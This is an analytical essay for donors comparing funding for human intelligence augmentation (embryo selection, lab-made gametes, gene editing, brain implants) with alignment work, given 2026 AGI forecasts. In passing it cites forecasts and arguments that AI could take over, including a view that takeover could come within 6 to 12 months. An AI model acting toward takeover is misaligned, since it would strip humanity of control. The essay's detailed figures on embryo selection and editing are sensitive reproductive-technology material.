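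Very strict pauses, however, reduce the gain from faster augmentation. If a pause lowered the hazard to 0.5%, the gain would fall to 2.0 points, and if it eliminated the hazard, there would be no gain.

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023), Benson-Tilsen wrote that if alignment is too hard for today's researchers but not for enhanced ones, producing enhanced humans a year sooner is "almost as valuable" as delaying AGI by a year. He has since called the two equally valuable for any single long-term exit from AI risk.

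In the model, they are exactly equal for any pattern of hazards, as long as the pause delays every possible date of ruin by a year and doesn't affect the plan.

However, a pause might well delay the augmentation plan too. Limits on computing power could slow the AI tools that biologists use, or donors might lose interest in augmentation once AGI seemed less urgent. If each year of pause delayed the plan by half a year, that year would be worth only as much as speeding up the plan by half a year. If the pause delayed the plan as much as it delayed AGI research, it would have no benefit in this model, though it could still help alignment researchers.

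A year of pause and a year of faster augmentation can also differ in value if the pause makes only some years safer without shifting the rest. Suppose the hazard is 10% a year now but will be 2% a year by the time the plan finishes, whatever anyone does now. Making one present year safe raises the plan's chance of success by a relative 11% or so (1 ÷ 0.9), while finishing a year sooner raises it by only about 2% (1 ÷ 0.98). A donor who fears the next few years most should then be willing to pay about five times as much for the year of pause.

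### Certain ruin, certain success and independence

Benson-Tilsen makes several simplifying assumptions, which he doesn't claim are realistic. One is that AGI ruin is certain if the plan fails. Donors who think AGI could turn out well can correct for this by treating the hazard as the yearly chance that AGI arrives, and multiplying the gain by the chance that its arrival would be ruinous. This correction assumes that the first AGI determines whether the outcome is good or ruinous.

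He also assumes that the augmented people will solve alignment if they have long enough, with a very high chance of doing so within about 50 years, which he calls arguably optimistic. If AGI had a 50% chance of causing ruin and augmented people had a 30% chance of ever solving alignment, the gain at a 5% hazard would fall from 2.4 points to about 0.35. These corrections lower the gain but don't change the hazard at which it peaks.

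His assumption that the plan's progress is independent of AGI's arrival is harder to correct for, because the two could be linked in either direction.

- AI that is almost an AGI might speed up both the biology and the later research. If the ten stages took six months each instead of two years, the gain at a 10% hazard would rise from 0.43 points to about 1.8.
- AGI might take a long time because understanding intelligence is hard, which could make alignment slow too. If each stage took four years, the gain at a 2% hazard would fall from 3.9 points to about 2.7.
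- Augmented people might themselves bring AGI closer. A faster plan would then raise the hazard it was meant to outrun, and the gain could be negative.

The first of these links matters most to people who expect AGI soon, because it increases the gain when the hazard is high. But AI can shorten only the research. Children would still take 20 years to grow up, and that wait alone reduces the chance of success to about 12% at a 10% annual hazard and 1% at a 20% annual hazard.

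### When the danger comes early

The constant hazard makes the model most misleading for people with short timelines. Someone who thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving next year rarely thinks the chance would still be 20% in 2060 if AGI hadn't arrived by then. Such a long delay would be good reason to think that today's methods had stalled.

Suppose the hazard is 20% a year for ten years and 2% a year afterwards. The chance of ruin within the first decade is 89%, and the median time until ruin is still about three years, the same as with a constant 20% hazard. But the gain from having the method five years sooner is 0.5 points, about 80 times the 0.006 points in the table. The whole difference comes from the 11% of cases where the world survives the first decade.

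A donor who is unsure which hazard is right should reason in a similar way. The donor might think there is an 80% chance that the hazard is 20% a year and a 20% chance that it is 2%. Averaging the gains from the two cases correctly gives about 0.8 points, nearly all of it from the 2% case. Averaging the hazards first wrongly gives a gain of only 0.03 points, based on a hazard of 16.4% a year.

An early peak in the danger doesn't always favour augmentation. If the hazard fell to 0.1% after ten years, perhaps because governments had learned to enforce a ban, the gain would be only 0.05 points. Faster augmentation helps only if humanity survives the early years and is still in danger decades later. The donor therefore has to estimate how likely AGI is to arrive around the 2070s, and published forecasts seldom give a separate probability for that period.

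### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Published forecasts differ by more than 20 years, partly because they describe different events. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares several. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters with good records, defines AGI as AI that outperforms professionals in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost. The *State of AI Report*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it, so nobody can score the prediction properly.

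The AI Futures Project forecasts narrower milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) focuses on the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts two later milestones. A company would rather rely on a "superhuman AI researcher" alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task, and is the closest of the three milestones to what people in this debate mean by AGI.

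The laboratories' own dates are also early. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he said five to ten. He has admitted that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, a target rather than a forecast.

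| Forecaster and date (2026) | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May | AGI, as defined above | Median of 2050 |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project, August | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
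| Demis Hassabis, October | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| *State of AI Report*, October | AGI, undefined | 2027 |

The AI Futures forecasts all assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A donor who uses them in a model that includes a pause should add the effect of the pause separately.

A median AGI date of 2050 is about 23 years away, which implies a constant hazard of about 3% a year and a gain of 3.7 points. The institute counts only cases in which AGI arrives before 2100, so its panel's overall median would be somewhat later. On that forecast, AGI is no reason to reject augmentation, but the gain must still be corrected for the chance that AGI goes well or the augmented people fail.

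The shorter forecasts leave much more room for disagreement, because the value of faster augmentation under them depends on the probability they give to late dates. The AI Futures Project post explains that in August, Halstead thought his model too confident and cut its nearly 90% chance of an automated coder by 2035 to 80%. Suppose that an automated coder led quickly to ruin, that the world survived to 2035 in the remaining 20% of cases, and that the hazard was 2% a year from then on. The gain from faster augmentation would be about 0.9 percentage points. If the November evidence cut the 20% to 5%, the gain would be about 0.2 points. Moving the median from 2030 to 2027 would hardly affect the gain if the chance of reaching 2035 without an automated coder stayed the same.

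### The evidence of faster progress

The largest change in these forecasts came after METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal work. The Indian Express reports that METR found benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it. Users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the estimate staff had given for an earlier model a few months before.

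METR's conclusions matter because few of its researchers had expected such a speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Greenblatt, the safety researcher quoted earlier on misalignment risk, had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times faster this year. Lifland and colleagues infer a 1.7-fold AI-driven acceleration from the report. The AI Futures Project had given that less than a 4% chance in its most aggressive forecast in August.

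They then projected it forward in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Extending staff estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their main model that match METR's estimate of AI's contribution gives a median of February 2027.

Agreement between these methods is weaker support than it looks, because several of them start from Anthropic's data and the team calls METR's report its biggest single source. Outsiders also can't check that report thoroughly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in a statement carried by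 ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the evidence could have shown other developers how to go faster. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

Evidence from other companies is less dramatic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam measures the real tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google by how long a person would need to do them. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts had implied. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can score, while real research is messier. But he has almost no comparable data from Anthropic, so his figures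 don't directly contradict METR's.

The accuracy of past forecasts is a reason to give less weight to the late dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on political events, underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These results show who has recently judged the trend well, but not who can predict whether it will last until AGI.

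Others accept METR's findings but not Lifland's new date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He adds that small differences in how fast an exponential trend accelerates can change the predicted date a lot. The same post reports that Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause.

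### The case against confident short timelines

Benson-Tilsen's high opinion of augmentation follows partly from his AGI timelines, though it doesn't require AGI to be far away. He argues against being very confident that AGI is near, such as giving it more than an 80% chance of arriving within 15 years. In 2023 he gave it a 3–10% chance in the next 10 to 15 years and a 40–45% chance in the 45 years after that, with a median of around 2075. He said he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI would require. If the 40–45% is spread evenly over its 45 years, getting augmentation five years sooner removes 4.4 to 5 percentage points of risk, before any correction for failure.

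His main reason is that he thinks AGI needs ideas about intelligence that nobody has had yet. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they can acquire the results of human thinking without being able to produce such results themselves. Their rapid improvement is therefore weak evidence of how close they are to gaining that ability. He also points out that having AI write the code can't speed up research on new ideas much, because writing code was never what slowed it down.

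In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Benson-Tilsen, the alignment researcher Abram Demski put the chance of AI that rapidly improves itself at about 50% by 2029. He agreed that models did badly on truly novel problems and needed far more data than people do. But he thought developers had already overcome one limit of training models to copy human text, by also training them on problems whose answers a computer can check, and would probably find ways around other limits.

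Demski also argued that AI could become dangerous before it matches humans at everything, if it is good enough at AI research to help find whatever is still missing. Developers can keep trying until something works, so AI's many current weaknesses don't guarantee that AGI is far off. Benson-Tilsen replied that nobody had justified the inference from success on familiar tasks to success on tasks that need original ideas.

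The 2026 evidence favours Demski on some of these points. METR's findings suggest that AI is already speeding up the research that produces better AI, more than well-informed people expected. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have also proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers, and the proof has been checked by computer. In the debate, Demski had complained that models trying to prove new theorems tended to assume what they were supposed to prove. That weakness no longer seems to reliably stop them.

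A narrower version of Benson-Tilsen's argument still holds. We can't tell from a joint proof how many of the central ideas came from Claude, and mathematics gives an AI unusually clear feedback because a computer can check each step. The speed-up METR reports is in benchmark scores, and by McCandlish's summary, METR also concludes that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Hassabis says that models still need to learn continuously from experience, remember better and reason more consistently. Anyone who thinks one of these problems requires a fundamentally new idea can still assign a substantial probability to late dates.

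Yet a 3–10% chance of AGI by the late 2030s is harder to defend now than it was in 2023. Benson-Tilsen's more modest claim, that nobody should give AGI an 80% chance within 15 years, is also harder to defend, but augmentation could have some value even if that claim is wrong. If there is a 90% chance of AGI within 15 years, there is still a 10% chance that it takes longer, in which case children conceived soon could grow up in time to help.

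### Whether effort counts for more if AGI comes soon

A donor could accept that AGI may come late and still fund only work that helps if it comes early, because they think effort matters most in that case. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines that argument. It defines leverage as a strategy's expected impact given a particular timeline. To get the strategy's overall value, multiply its leverage in each timeline by that timeline's probability and add the results.

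The research group Forethought compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automatic by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Efforts to prevent an AI takeover have two advantages if the date is early. Fewer other people will have worked on the problem by then, and the risk is probably higher, so there is more of it to remove. Later dates give people time to learn more and build up resources. The effective altruism community has grown by about 10–25% a year, and money that can't be spent usefully in 2027 might pay for large projects in 2035.

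Forethought thinks people who already know the field well and can start work immediately probably have the most leverage on shorter timelines. For funders, it favours timelines closer to 2035. If AI research were automated by the end of 2027, a shortage of capable people would limit safety work more than a shortage of money, because new researchers need training and new organisations take time to grow. If there were a longer period of reliably controlled, roughly human-level AI, donors could also pay for very large amounts of AI labour.

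The group also considers how good the future would be if AI didn't take over, which most comparisons omit. Two of its researchers estimated this separately. They valued the 2035 future 29% and 54% more than the 2027 one, mainly because a sudden leap in AI could let a few people seize power. They valued it 93% and 58% more than the 2045 one, mainly because authoritarian governments might have more influence by then. They call the estimates rough and say that repeating the exercise on another day could have changed the order. A donor who counts only existential risk can include this factor only where the loss of a good future would be permanent.

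An augmentation method ready in 2031 would produce its first adults in about 2051, six years after the latest of Forethought's three dates. Forethought's reasons for expecting lower leverage on takeover risk in 2045 would probably apply even more strongly by 2051. Governments and other donors would have had longer to notice the danger and pay for safety work, so the risk might already be lower.

That argument weakens the case for augmentation less than it first seems to, because spending more in 2050 can't shorten the 20 years it takes to raise a child. Forethought itself notes that postponing all work for long timelines has a downside. A donor could save money meant for alignment research and hire researchers later, but anyone who wants augmented adults in 2051 has to fund the biology research now.

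The more likely a donor thinks AGI is before 2050, the more effective augmentation grants must be to compete with alignment grants. Suppose alignment grants help only if AGI arrives before 2050 and augmentation grants only if it arrives later. If the chance of AGI before 2050 is 85%, then to match a dollar for alignment, a dollar for augmentation would have to remove about 5.7 times as much risk in the later period as the alignment dollar removes in the earlier one. The multiple rises to 19 if the chance is 95%. Alignment research would also help if AGI came late, which raises both figures.

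## How much intelligence could be raised, and how soon

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already raise a child's expected IQ by a few points, but nobody can yet produce the gain of 30 to 50 points that strong augmentation would require. A donor who wants to speed up strong augmentation has to judge which missing steps more funding could complete, and how long the resulting children would take to become researchers.

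### How embryo selection works

In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body and then transfers an embryo to the womb. Staff can first take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents can then ask for the embryo with the highest score for intelligence. Its expected advantage over an embryo picked at random is:

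gain = *i*(*n*) × *r* × *σ*

Here *i*(*n*) is the expected value of the highest of *n* random draws from a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The within-family genetic standard deviation, *σ*, is the typical spread in IQ that genes cause among full siblings. The score's accuracy, *r*, is the correlation between siblings' scores and their true genetic values for IQ.

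In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) calculated how much embryo selection would raise IQ if the score predicted perfectly (*r* = 1) and *σ* were 7.5 points. Choosing the best of 2 embryos would add about 4 points, the best of 10 about 11.5 and the best of 100 about 19. Their value for *σ* was cautious, so the true ceiling could be somewhat higher.

The expected gain from embryo selection grows slowly with the number of embryos, because the best of 100 isn't likely to be much better than the best of 10. Even with a perfect polygenic score, a couple would need tens of billions of embryos to expect a gain of 50 IQ points from a single round of selection.

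### What studies of siblings found

A genetic score's accuracy among unrelated people overstates its value to parents choosing between embryos. Some of that accuracy comes from the fact that children with high scores also tend to have richer and better-educated parents. A couple's embryos all have the same parents, so only comparisons between siblings show how well a score can rank them.

*Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) tested a polygenic score on non-identical twins from England and Wales. When adult twins' scores differed by one standard deviation, their general ability differed by 0.15 standard deviations on average, half the figure for unrelated adults. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), a study of a score that the company Herasight sells, reports 0.448 for siblings, three times as high.

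Siblings' scores vary only about 71% (1 ÷ √2) as much as unrelated people's. If *δ* is the published figure and one standard deviation is 15 IQ points, then:

*r* × *σ* = *δ* × 15 ÷ √2

This comes to about 1.6 points for the twin study and 4.8 for Herasight's. Multiplying by *i*(*n*) gives the expected gains in IQ points.

| Accuracy assumed | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
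| Perfect score, *σ* = 7.5 (Shulman and Bostrom) | 4.2 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |
| Herasight, corrected for test error | 2.7 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| Herasight, uncorrected | 2.1 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| Lin and colleagues, adults | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

The two Herasight rows differ because one is corrected for measurement error. Most of the siblings in Herasight's study had taken a test of only 13 questions, which measures intelligence with a lot of error, so the researchers estimated how well the score would predict a perfect measurement. This correction is standard and appropriate for parents who care more about ability than about performance on a short test. Lin and colleagues made no such correction in their twin study, but even Herasight's uncorrected figure is more than twice theirs. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the upper end of the twin study's margin of error is only about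 0.23. The twin study used a score based on research from 2018, while Herasight combined many more sources of data.

Outsiders can't fully check how much Herasight improved on the older score, because the company kept its method secret. All three reviewers of the paper initially asked for the algorithm, and one strongly recommended rejection without it. The journal published the paper but noted that nobody could independently verify the score's accuracy, which is the paper's most important number. The twin study comes from a university, and its code is public.

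*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, by a sceptical geneticist, estimated that selecting among 10 embryos could add at most about 6 IQ points. This limit comes from a large sibling study in which common genetic variants explained 14% of differences in test scores. Herasight's figure of 7.3 points is higher, but the two may be compatible. If the tests in that study were as unreliable as Herasight's main test, correcting for their error would raise the 14% to about 23% and the limit to about 7.8 points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis from 2016–2017, put the limit at 9 points. Even by the optimistic estimates, better polygenic scores would add little more unless they also used rare variants.

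Companies' own predictions are at the high end. Herasight's online calculator predicted a gain of about 7 IQ points from choosing among 10 embryos, according to a reader of the magazine Aporia. Heliospect quietly began offering selection for intelligence around 2023, with a predicted gain of about 3 to 7 points, according to *How to Make Superbabies*. Any children born to those first customers are still too young for a reliable IQ test, so nobody can yet compare the predicted gains with real ones.

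### Lost embryos and other traits

Most couples don't have 10 healthy embryos to choose from. *Superbabies putting the pieces together* puts the yield of a typical IVF cycle at about five, and some of those won't lead to a birth. Herasight's calculator assumed that the chosen embryo would always lead to a birth.

Suppose each transferred embryo has an illustrative 50% chance of becoming a baby, and parents transfer embryos in order of score, starting with the highest. With Herasight's corrected accuracy, the expected gain falls from 7.3 points to 5.3 with 10 embryos, and from 5.5 to 3.1 with five. About 3% of couples with five embryos would have no baby. With Lin and colleagues' accuracy, the expected gain from five embryos is about 1 point.

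Choosing an embryo by its score also leaves most of the variation in a child's IQ to chance. A comment on *The practical guide to superbabies* puts the standard deviation of a random embryo's eventual IQ at 10.6 points, and knowing the embryo's score reduces it only to 9.3. In April 2026 Herasight charged about $50,000 for a service that included IQ, and about $20,000 for one that covered only health.

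Selecting for intelligence changes other traits too, because many genetic variants affect more than one. Herasight's researchers looked at 20 psychological traits in American children and found that higher scores went with fewer symptoms of psychosis and attention disorders. They didn't find the increase in autistic traits that some people had feared. Among siblings, higher scores went with lower rates of high blood pressure, but not with more happiness. These results are reassuring for a gain of a few points, but the psychological results compare children from different families, so upbringing could explain some of them.

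The geneticist also cites a study with a result that nobody has explained. Variants that seemed to raise intelligence in the people carrying them tended to go with lower intelligence in their children, once the researchers allowed for what the children had inherited. He suspects an unrecognised error in the data rather than a real opposite effect. Until researchers find the cause, parents can't be sure exactly what they are selecting for when they use a score.

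### From a few points to fifty

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen divides strong reprogenetics into four tasks. Researchers have to know which genome to aim for, make a cell with that genome, learn which epigenetic state leads to healthy development, and put the cell into that state. He considers the last task the main obstacle. Epigenetic marks are chemical tags that control which genes a cell uses. A natural egg or sperm has the right marks, but a cell that has spent months in a laboratory dish usually doesn't.

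He thinks geneticists have done well enough on the first. If a score explains about one ninth of the variation in IQ, its correlation with IQ is one third. A genome 10 standard deviations above average on the score should then give an IQ about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points, above average.

That calculation uses accuracy among unrelated people, but accuracy between siblings is a better guide to what a changed genome would do. With Herasight's sibling accuracy of 0.448, the same genome would add 67 points. With Lin and colleagues' 0.15, it would add about 22, less than strong augmentation requires. This disagreement changes the gain from ordinary embryo selection by a few points, but it matters much more here because it affects whether present scores are good enough for strong augmentation.

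Any such figure also relies on extending a straight line far beyond the people in the data. Lin and colleagues found no sign that the line bends within the normal range, but nobody has observed a person 10 standard deviations above average on these scores. Animal breeders have gone much further, raising the weight of chickens by about 40 standard deviations over their wild ancestors, mostly by combining existing variants. But modern chickens are unhealthy, and breeders had many generations to correct mistakes. *How to Make Superbabies* attributes the poor health to breeders' priorities, but still advises staying close to the natural human range in the first generation.

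GeneSmith, a software developer who runs a gene-editing start-up, published that essay with a co-founder in February 2025. Much of what follows about the state of laboratory work comes from it. The two know the field well, but they were about to raise money for one of the methods they describe.

### Eggs and sperm from stem cells

Scientists can turn skin cells into stem cells, which can become other kinds of cell. If they could turn stem cells into eggs, a couple could have hundreds of embryos instead of five. About half a dozen companies, including Conception and Ovelle, were trying to make eggs this way in early 2025. Conception copies the natural process by growing supporting cells around the developing eggs. Ovelle wants to replace those cells with the proteins they supply, which could be much faster because eggs take a long time to mature naturally.

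Nobody has yet had a baby through iterated embryo selection. *Iterated embryo selection*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, says the median forecast for the first such birth on the prediction site Metaculus is 2036 in one version and 2033 in another.

More eggs alone would not be enough for strong augmentation, since choosing the best of 1,000 embryos with Herasight's accuracy would add only about 15 IQ points. Laboratory-made eggs matter more as a step in other methods, because an egg grown from an edited stem cell would carry all the edits. The child would get only half of its genome from that egg, so the gain would be about half that from editing both parents' contributions.

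Sperm may be easier. Scientists could edit the cells that produce sperm and put them back into the testicles, where the sperm would mature naturally. Researchers grew human cells of this kind in the laboratory in 2020, and similar transplants in monkeys have produced working sperm. The monkeys first had chemotherapy to clear out their existing sperm-producing cells, a treatment few prospective fathers would accept.

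### Repeated selection in the laboratory

Reliable methods for making eggs and sperm would let scientists run several generations of selection before anyone was born. They would pick the best embryo from each of several couples, turn its cells into eggs and sperm, combine eggs and sperm from different couples' embryos, and select again. Each round would take months instead of a human generation.

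Gains add up because each round mixes the chosen genomes into new combinations. If each round selected the best of 10 embryos and added 7.3 points, seven rounds would add about 50. At the twin study's accuracy, the same gain would take about 20 rounds. But later rounds would add less unless many couples contributed, because the embryos would become more alike. The final child would also be a distant descendant of every contributing couple, which many parents may not want.

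Benson-Tilsen prefers a version without embryos. Eggs and sperm form through meiosis, a cell division that shuffles a person's two sets of chromosomes and passes on one. If scientists could trigger meiosis in cells that kept growing afterwards, they could select the best resulting cells, fuse them and repeat. He estimates that this could raise a genome's score by more than 10 standard deviations in a few months, for very roughly $100,000. Nobody can yet trigger meiosis in this way, and the final cell would still need the right epigenetic marks.

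### Chromosome selection

An embryo gets 23 chromosomes from each parent, and embryo selection accepts or rejects all 46 together. Chromosome selection would instead build an egg or sperm from the best individual chromosomes. GeneSmith suggests using tiny instruments to move chromosomes from several sperm into one egg.

A simple model shows why this could be powerful. Suppose each parent passes on one of two versions of each chromosome, all chromosomes matter equally, and the score's spread among siblings is *s* points. If scientists could always choose the better version, the expected gain would be:

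√46 × 0.80 × *s*

The factor 0.80 is the average absolute value of a normally distributed number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With Herasight's accuracy (*s* = 4.8), the gain is about 26 points, compared with 7 for the best of 10 embryos. With the twin study's accuracy, the gain is about 9 points. Scientists could increase the gain by choosing among chromosomes from more than two parents, or by using the extra variation created when chromosomes exchange segments.

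The method's main advantage is that chromosomes from natural eggs and sperm already have the right epigenetic marks. Reading DNA normally destroys the cell, so scientists would still have to find a way to identify a chromosome without destroying it, and then move dozens of chromosomes without damage. In early 2025 almost nobody had tried. GeneSmith thought the method might work within a couple of years if the research was straightforward and the researchers were lucky, but the lack of experiments makes that estimate hard to assess.

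### Editing many sites at once

Gene editing could change the variants directly. GeneSmith and the co-founder calculate that 500 edits, chosen with existing data, would raise an embryo's expected IQ by about 50 points, while choosing the best of 500 embryos would add only 12.

To get that gain, scientists need to know which variants cause the difference. A variant with no effect of its own can still help a score rank embryos if it is usually inherited with one that matters, but editing it would achieve nothing. Part of a variant's apparent effect may also come from family background, which editing cannot change. If family background accounted for half the estimated effect, 500 edits would add about 25 points.

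He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, made the first gene-edited babies in 2018 by injecting editing proteins into embryos, and GeneSmith reports that all three children were healthy six years later. Scientists using this method can make perhaps five edits in the first day, before the embryo's cells divide and start to differ from one another. So few edits might prevent some diseases but would barely affect intelligence.

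Editing stem cells gives scientists time to check each change and discard damaged cells. In early 2025 the record was about 10 successive edits, far short of the hundreds scientists would need. They would then have to turn an edited cell into a baby, which is difficult because stem cells lose the ability to form a whole body soon after they are removed from the embryo.

The stem cell biologist Sergiy Velychko may have found a way to restore that ability. He altered one of the proteins that turn skin cells into stem cells and called the result super-SOX. In December 2023, his team reported in *Cell* that super-SOX produced cells much like those of a very early embryo. According to GeneSmith, mice grown from these cells were far more likely to reach adulthood than mice made with the standard protein, and one cell line led to live births 90% of the time. Some of the cells had lost imprinting,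 the epigenetic marks that show which parent a gene came from. Human cells looked promising in the dish, but scientists still have to show that the method can produce healthy monkeys.

If super-SOX fails, scientists could put an edited cell's nucleus into an egg, the method that produced Dolly the sheep. Many animals made this way have birth defects, so the method isn't currently safe for people.

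Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who has written a book on the future of reproduction, dismisses editing for intelligence. He said in *The Billionaire Broligarchs Want to Live Forever* (Paul Froelich: Uncensored, 2026) that cutting a single gene could be catastrophic and that the technique would remain out of reach for a very long time. His warning about damage applies to each of the hundreds of edits. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing serious, undetected harm, 500 edits would cause at least one such harm in about 39% of embryos. Scientists would need extremely reliable checks as well as better editing tools.

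### Raising the intelligence of adults

Adults could start work on alignment as soon as a method of raising their intelligence succeeded. The most direct idea is to edit the genes in their brain cells. Gene editors would have to reach billions of cells, and they sometimes damage DNA. Many of the relevant genes also have their effect in childhood. Benson-Tilsen puts the optimistic limit at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, which would still count as strong augmentation.

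Engineers can build brain–computer interfaces, but nobody knows what program the computer should run to make the brain better at original thinking. Benson-Tilsen sees more promise in using electronics to link distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains, because neurons may learn to use the new connections. According to his overview, current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and a large effect would probably need more than a million. Today's electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from. Linking two people might require about a hundredth as many connections, but the benefit is less certain.

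An answer in *What does LessWrong EA think of human intelligence* puts the shortfall higher, with a guess that Neuralink, which makes brain implants, would need about 100,000 times its present capacity to match the bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. If each tenfold increase took five years, going from 10,000 connections to a million would take 10 years, and closing the larger gap would take 25.

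Whole-brain emulation would let researchers study and improve the copied brain. Scientists partly understand what happens in a neuron within a second, but know little about the slower changes that thinking also depends on. Benson-Tilsen fears that a half-successful emulation would help people build AGI, and that errors in the copy could distort the person's values. A commenter on his overview noted that traders on the prediction site Manifold put the chance of emulation by 2039 at 48%. Another replied that such markets are weak evidence about anything more than a year away, because traders prefer bets that pay out sooner.

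Benson-Tilsen argues that adult methods may take as long as reprogenetics despite their head start. Geneticists can learn from billions of people who already carry different variants, but nobody has similar data on brain implants or drugs. A researcher who tries one on a volunteer may wait a year for a single result. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it would make a person better at philosophy. He also expects adult methods to attract less money, because few healthy adults want brain surgery, while reprogenetics appeals to parents who want healthy children. According to *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification*, a key difficulty is finding any method that researchers have good reason to think would raise general intelligence.

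The strongest reply is that adult methods have a very large head start of 20 years. If reprogenetics takes six years to develop, an adult method could take 25 and still produce augmented researchers sooner. An adult method could also be the better bet even if it were much less likely to work. At a 5% annual hazard, humanity has a 36% chance of lasting another 20 years, so an adult method ready on the same date as reprogenetics would be equally valuable if it were 36% as likely to succeed, assuming equal gains. At a 10% hazard, it would need to be only 12% as likely to succeed.

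Benson-Tilsen accepts much of this, and says he would probably join a project to augment adults' intelligence if one existed on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without one, he thinks adult methods are a poor bet because there is no clear path. His argument is convincing for implants and emulation as they stand, but it doesn't justify ignoring small experiments that might reveal a path, especially for a donor who expects advanced AI soon.

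### What the technical work would cost

Most of the projects that GeneSmith describes are cheap by the standards of AI research. These were the estimates in February 2025.

| Project | Cost | What the money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Chromosome selection | $1–3 million | A year of work to find out whether it is feasible |
| Super-SOX in monkeys | $4 million | A first test of whether the cells can pass genes to the next generation |
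| Multi-site editing | $8 million | Significant progress towards dozens or hundreds of edits in a stem cell |
| Eggs from stem cells (Ovelle's approach) | $50 million | Progress about a year sooner |

A year after publishing his paper, Velychko had received only about $100,000 through GeneSmith, so an extra million might have made a big difference to his project. But these sums would pay only for early steps, not a finished method. Super-SOX would probably need more money after the first $4 million to show that edited cells can become adult monkeys.

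One participant in a forum discussion estimated that the whole technical stage would cost $200 million to $1 billion. This is a rough guess, but it is plausible given that the first steps in the table alone add up to about $65 million. The estimate does not cover the clinics or the cost of raising the children.

Only the estimate for eggs includes how much time the money would save, which is a year. Saving that year would bring strong augmentation forward only if no other step, such as epigenetic correction, took longer than the work on eggs. GeneSmith therefore favours funding several routes together, which also makes it more likely that at least one will work.

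### From the first grant to the first researchers

Even outstanding thinkers need time to learn a field. John von Neumann finished his doctorate at 22, and Einstein published special relativity at 26. So 20 years from birth to useful research is optimistic, and 25 is a safer assumption.

The table gives two possible schedules for reprogenetics if serious funding began in 2027. In the fast case, one of the cheaper routes works almost at once, and AI may help with the biology. In the slow case, the first ordinary birth from laboratory-made eggs comes in 2036, as in the later Metaculus forecast, and researchers need several more years to add repeated selection or editing and make it safe.

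| Stage | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Serious funding begins | 2027 | 2027 |
| A strong method produces healthy adult monkeys | 2031 | 2042 |
| First strongly augmented children are born | 2033 | 2045 |
| The first of them do useful research | 2053, at age 20 | 2070, at age 25 |
| Large numbers have joined them | 2058 | 2080 |

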